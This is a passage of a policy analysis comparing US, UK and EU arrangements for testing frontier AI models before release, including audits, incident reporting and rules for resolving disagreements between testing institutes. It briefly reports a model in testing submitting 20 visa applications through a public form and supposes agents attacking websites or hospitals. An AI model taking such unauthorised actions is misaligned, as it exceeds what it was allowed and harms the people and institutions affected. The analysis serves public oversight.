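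The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If Halden, the hypothetical developer, planned to give its model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets a maximum but no minimum, so two days of access would also comply.

The order does not say whether the UK institute counts as a trusted partner. If the institute does, a developer following the framework would give the model to American officials first, as the White House asked in September. But the stated purpose of early access for partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and a foreign government's testers do not obviously fit that purpose.

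A developer doesn't have to take part. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An adverse finding also has little effect on the developer. Once the NSA has designated a model, the developer can offer access, but the order does not require it to delay the release or add safeguards. The order might affect the owners of vulnerable software more, because it also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs.

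The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stressed that the government was inviting developers to take part rather than compelling them. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official who announced the framework did not immediately say which measurements the government would use or how it would report the results. Anthropic received an invitation to discuss the tests at the White House the next day, and OpenAI and Google reportedly did too.

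In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. It suggested that Congress consider how the government's order to Anthropic in June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, might affect companies' compliance.

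In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers are allowed to do only limited outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Liu argued that another layer of review wouldn't cost too much because many of the centers already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

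This would be a useful check on the NSA's measurements, but the centers Liu has in mind work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The British government could then see whether its institute could qualify, and could cite the criteria if officials in Washington turned the institute down.

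### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits" to check that their models act as intended. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the layers include the company's own evaluations, an audit by an external firm and a review by its board of directors.

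Each company chooses its external auditor, so the auditor, unlike either institute, has a reason to soften bad news to keep a client. An audit may also cover different things from an institute's test. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedures without measuring how dangerous the model is. A developer could therefore get a clean audit for a model that the UK institute had found easy to jailbreak.

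A bad audit would presumably go to the board, which already has authority over the company. The accord has no known penalty for ignoring it. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

Signing the accord might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring its auditor, the commission could argue that the advertising was deceptive. No such case is known, and one would punish the false claim, not the release of a dangerous model.

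Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary promises like these were not enough. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), the groups called for binding government safety standards and argued that audits had to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", but the accord met neither demand.

### Must developers report security incidents?

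Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate policy and recommend ways to oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office. All four report to the president and his chief of staff.

Within a week the force declared that companies had to disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the force's statement called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The force did not specify any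 penalty or means of enforcement.

The presidential task force's statement probably did not create a legal duty. A task force normally needs a statute, a regulation or a contract to impose obligations on private companies, and the reports of the statement do not mention one. Executive Order 14409 would not provide that legal basis, because it doesn't require companies to report anything.

Clayton's remarks the following week suggest that the rule was unfinished. In an interview on 17 October, he said the public wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and that companies were responsible if their products hacked websites. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force was still considering mandatory reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning that "a failure to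 take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

Prosecutors could use existing law in some cases. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing computer-crime statutes against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. But those statutes generally require intent, which a developer could argue it lacked if its agent unexpectedly attacked a website during a test.

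Even a binding rule would cover only events, so a company would have to report that its agent had broken into a hospital, but not that an institute had found the agent capable of doing so. The Straits Times nevertheless saw the statement as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements was weakening.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Only Congress could create a general duty in the United States to submit models for testing. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain systems before deployment, although its title suggests it is more about discrimination than cyberattacks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models.

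Congress could also write the US center into law. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young led an attempt in 2024 with the Future of AI Innovation Act, but it did not pass. Such a law would give the center duties and a name that a commerce secretary could not change by announcement. It might also protect the center's budget and require it to publish. But it would not require developers to hand over a model or act on a finding unless Congress added those duties separately.

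Illinois, California and New York have passed laws on auditing or reporting by frontier developers. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes the results of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. California can fine companies up to $1 million for violations, and New York can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations.

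Neither state requires a government test before release, so neither relies on the US center to run one. A company could publish an alarming assessment, release the model anyway and still comply with the disclosure rules. The laws do make hiding a finding riskier, especially if an institute has published its own. The groups behind the September letter wanted Congress to set a minimum and let states go further, because a weak federal law could otherwise replace stronger state ones.

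### Britain's promised AI bill

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but more than a year after taking office the party had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained about the delay and called for a law banning the development of superintelligence, with the UK institute as the regulator.

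In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he did not say what would count as failure. He also said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers. A month later the UK institute missed pre-deployment testing of Mythos 5.1. This was arguably the sort of failure he had in mind, but the government responded by lobbying rather than legislating.

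Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September, but the government has not announced one since. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government's main statement on AI safety that autumn, mentions only the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill would require essential services, data centres and certain IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would introduce tougher fines for those that neglect their security. It might apply to an AI company's data centre in Britain, but it would not require the company to let anyone test its models.

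Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the UK institute the power to compel access.

#### The November letter and the standards it promised

The institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about their concerns, and the government published the letter on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

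According to a fuller account of the letter in the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks. They would cover monitoring of frontier models, openness about research that AI systems carry out, and risk management. The directors also observed that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to their own limits.

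Standards on monitoring and risk management would not specify what a developer should do when the UK institute and the US center disagree, but they could make disagreements easier to resolve. If a standard set how long a test should last and whether the model's safeguards should be off, a company would have less freedom to pick the more convenient result.

Voluntary standards can also gain legal force later. In 2025 the British government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI and took it to a European standards body to develop into a global standard, according to techUK's *Government responds to call for views*. One of the code's 13 principles is appropriate testing and evaluation. Government buyers can write such a standard into contracts, and a court hearing a negligence claim might use it as evidence of what a careful developer would do. All of this takes time and depends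 on enough companies adopting the standard.

Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027. One of the four principles he proposed is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, so the compact might be the first international agreement to address whose findings count. Few people know what form it will take, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek news site Enikos relays in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham will need American and Chinese support. Politico expected private talks rather than a substantive step when he takes over the presidency in Miami in December.

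#### The meeting of 4 December

The companies' meeting in London on 4 December produced no decisions about testing. King Charles III received representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at Buckingham Palace, along with Burnham. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes transatlantic relations, published ten principles that came out of the King's earlier meeting with technology executives in Scotland. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* calls them the Dumfries House Principles.

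King Charles III and tech leaders unveiled a set of principles, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must stay in control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Boursorama's *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"* reports that the foundation said the principles were not meant to impose a system of regulation. A developer could endorse every reported principle and still refuse to give the UK institute its next model to test.

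### The European Commission's stronger powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission powers over general-purpose models that neither institute has. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The Act does not require every model to pass a Commission test before release, so an evaluation may come after launch. It also does not oblige the Commission to accept a British or American finding, although a worrying report from either institute could give the Commission a reason to investigate.

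The table compares the instruments. "None" means that the known terms include no such provision.

| Instrument | Who tests | Must the developer submit? | What follows from an adverse finding | Recognition of foreign findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; the NSA rules on the result | No | Developer may offer up to 30 days' access | None |
| White House Accord | The company and an external firm it chooses | No; voluntary promise | Board review | None |
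| Super Intelligence Force statement | Nobody; it covers incidents | Reporting called an obligation; legal basis unclear | Company expected to repair the harm | None |
| California and New York laws | The developer | No government test; disclosure required | Fines for breaking the law, not for the finding itself | None |
| UK institute's current arrangements | The UK institute | No | Developer decides | Sharing with the US center, but no duty to accept its results |
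| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | Yes, if the Commission demands access | Possible restriction, recall or fine | None |

### Statutory access for the UK institute

The most direct British remedy would be a law requiring any developer that wanted to offer a frontier model in Britain to give it to the institute a fixed number of weeks before release, in a version without safeguards if the institute asked for one. A company that refused would pay a fine or lose the right to sell the model in Britain. Parliament could keep the institute as a testing body, without the power to approve or block releases, and still end its dependence on developers' goodwill.

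The best objection to such a law is that Britain could not enforce it if the United States were determined to block it. If the Commerce Department required an export licence before Anthropic could share a model with foreigners, as it did in June, Anthropic could not obey both countries' laws. It would almost certainly obey its home government and leave the British market if necessary. British customers would lose the product, and the institute would still not have the model.

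An access law would help against informal pressure, which is the ordinary case, but not against a formal American order. The September request was not a legal order, so a company with a British legal duty could have told the White House that it had to share the model with the British institute. To prevent that, American officials would have had to issue a formal order against a close ally's testing institute, which they might have been unwilling to do.

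A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would miss those that companies use only internally. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's directors warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Parliament could cover internal use at Google DeepMind's London offices, but it would have trouble justifying jurisdiction over a model used only in California.

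### Recognizing each other's findings

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept the other's test results for certain purposes, so a developer would not have to repeat the tests. Britain and the United States already do something similar for medicines. Each country's regulator can rely on the other's factory inspections but still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine. For AI, the US center might accept a British result on jailbreaks, and the UK institute might accept an American result on nuclear weapons, where the Americans can use classified information.

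However, neither country currently requires a test, so accepting the other's would not spare a developer any legal obligation. The US center has also stopped publishing assessments of models, and it may not be able to share classified ones. A British minister who agreed to accept American findings without seeing them would need a good deal of trust in the center, especially while the White House was drawing the center closer to itself.

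The two governments could respond to this by first agreeing on test methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that testers in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations. If both bodies ran an agreed test in Inspect and shared the full records, neither would have to accept the other's conclusion without seeing the evidence. They could start by recognizing results on unclassified subjects and leave out weapons design. This would reduce how often both bodies test the same model, but it would not decide whose finding prevails when they do.

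### Joint tests with a rule for disagreement

The institutes could also resume the joint tests of late 2024 and add a rule for conflicting results, which those tests lacked. Agreeing beforehand on the model version, time limit, tools and number of attempts would prevent some conflicts.

The two governments and the developer would have to choose a rule for the disagreements that remained. If each institute had a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one, and their errors were independent, the choice of rule would make a large difference.

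| Rule for adding safeguards | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one named institute | 30% | 10% |
| Act if either institute finds danger | 9% | 19% |
| Act only if both find danger | 51% | 1% |

If a finding from either institute is enough to trigger action, a dangerous model gets through only when both institutes miss it, which has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3). This approach also produces nearly twice as many false alarms as relying on one institute. That tradeoff looks worthwhile where a missed danger could mean a widespread cyberattack and a false alarm means a few weeks' delay. The advantage shrinks if the institutes make the same mistakes. Two teams using the same software and tasks may both overlook the same ability, so the institutes should share enough to make their results comparable but keep some tests of their own.

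American officials would probably object that acting on either finding lets a British agency delay an American product. Developers might add that each extra week costs them money and that a rival outside the scheme could release first.

The governments could limit the consequences of a finding. A finding by one institute might trigger a ten-day retest with staff from both institutes present, during which the developer would keep its stricter safeguards in place. If the institutes still disagreed, the developer could choose which result to follow, but it would have to publish both results and its reasons. Neither government would have a veto. This rule might be too weak for people who want binding regulation, but it is probably closer to what the US government would accept, and developers could add it to their existing memoranda without waiting for a new law.

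### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Amodei raised the idea again in a November essay on legislation, where he also called for risk assessments, testing and auditing, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

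An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop instead of receiving it shortly before launch. This would relieve the time pressure that limited the institutes' tests of o1 and Astra. An evaluator who saw a dangerous ability emerge could report it while the company might still be able to change the training. Embedding would also let an outsider see the models a company uses internally and decisions such as which test results to count.

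Such evaluators could easily lose their independence. They would work beside the company's staff every day, under confidentiality agreements, and the company could end the arrangement if they became troublesome. If it also paid them, they would have much the same conflict of interest as the auditors under the White House Accord.

Supporters can point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work full time on site. They work for a regulator that can order a reactor to shut down, and the plant's owner can't dismiss them. AI evaluators would need similar protection. Someone other than the company would have to appoint and pay them, and they would have to be free to report a serious danger to a public body without the company's permission. The companies are not known to have pledged any of this.

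A columnist in Mint's *AI oversight* suggested the UK institute for the job, because it has no commercial conflicts and is some distance from Silicon Valley. It also has the staff. But British officials would be working inside American companies on models that Washington did not want them to see before its own review in September. The White House would be more likely to accept American evaluators. If the companies admitted only Americans, the UK institute would still test models in the last weeks before release, after the American evaluators had watched them for months.
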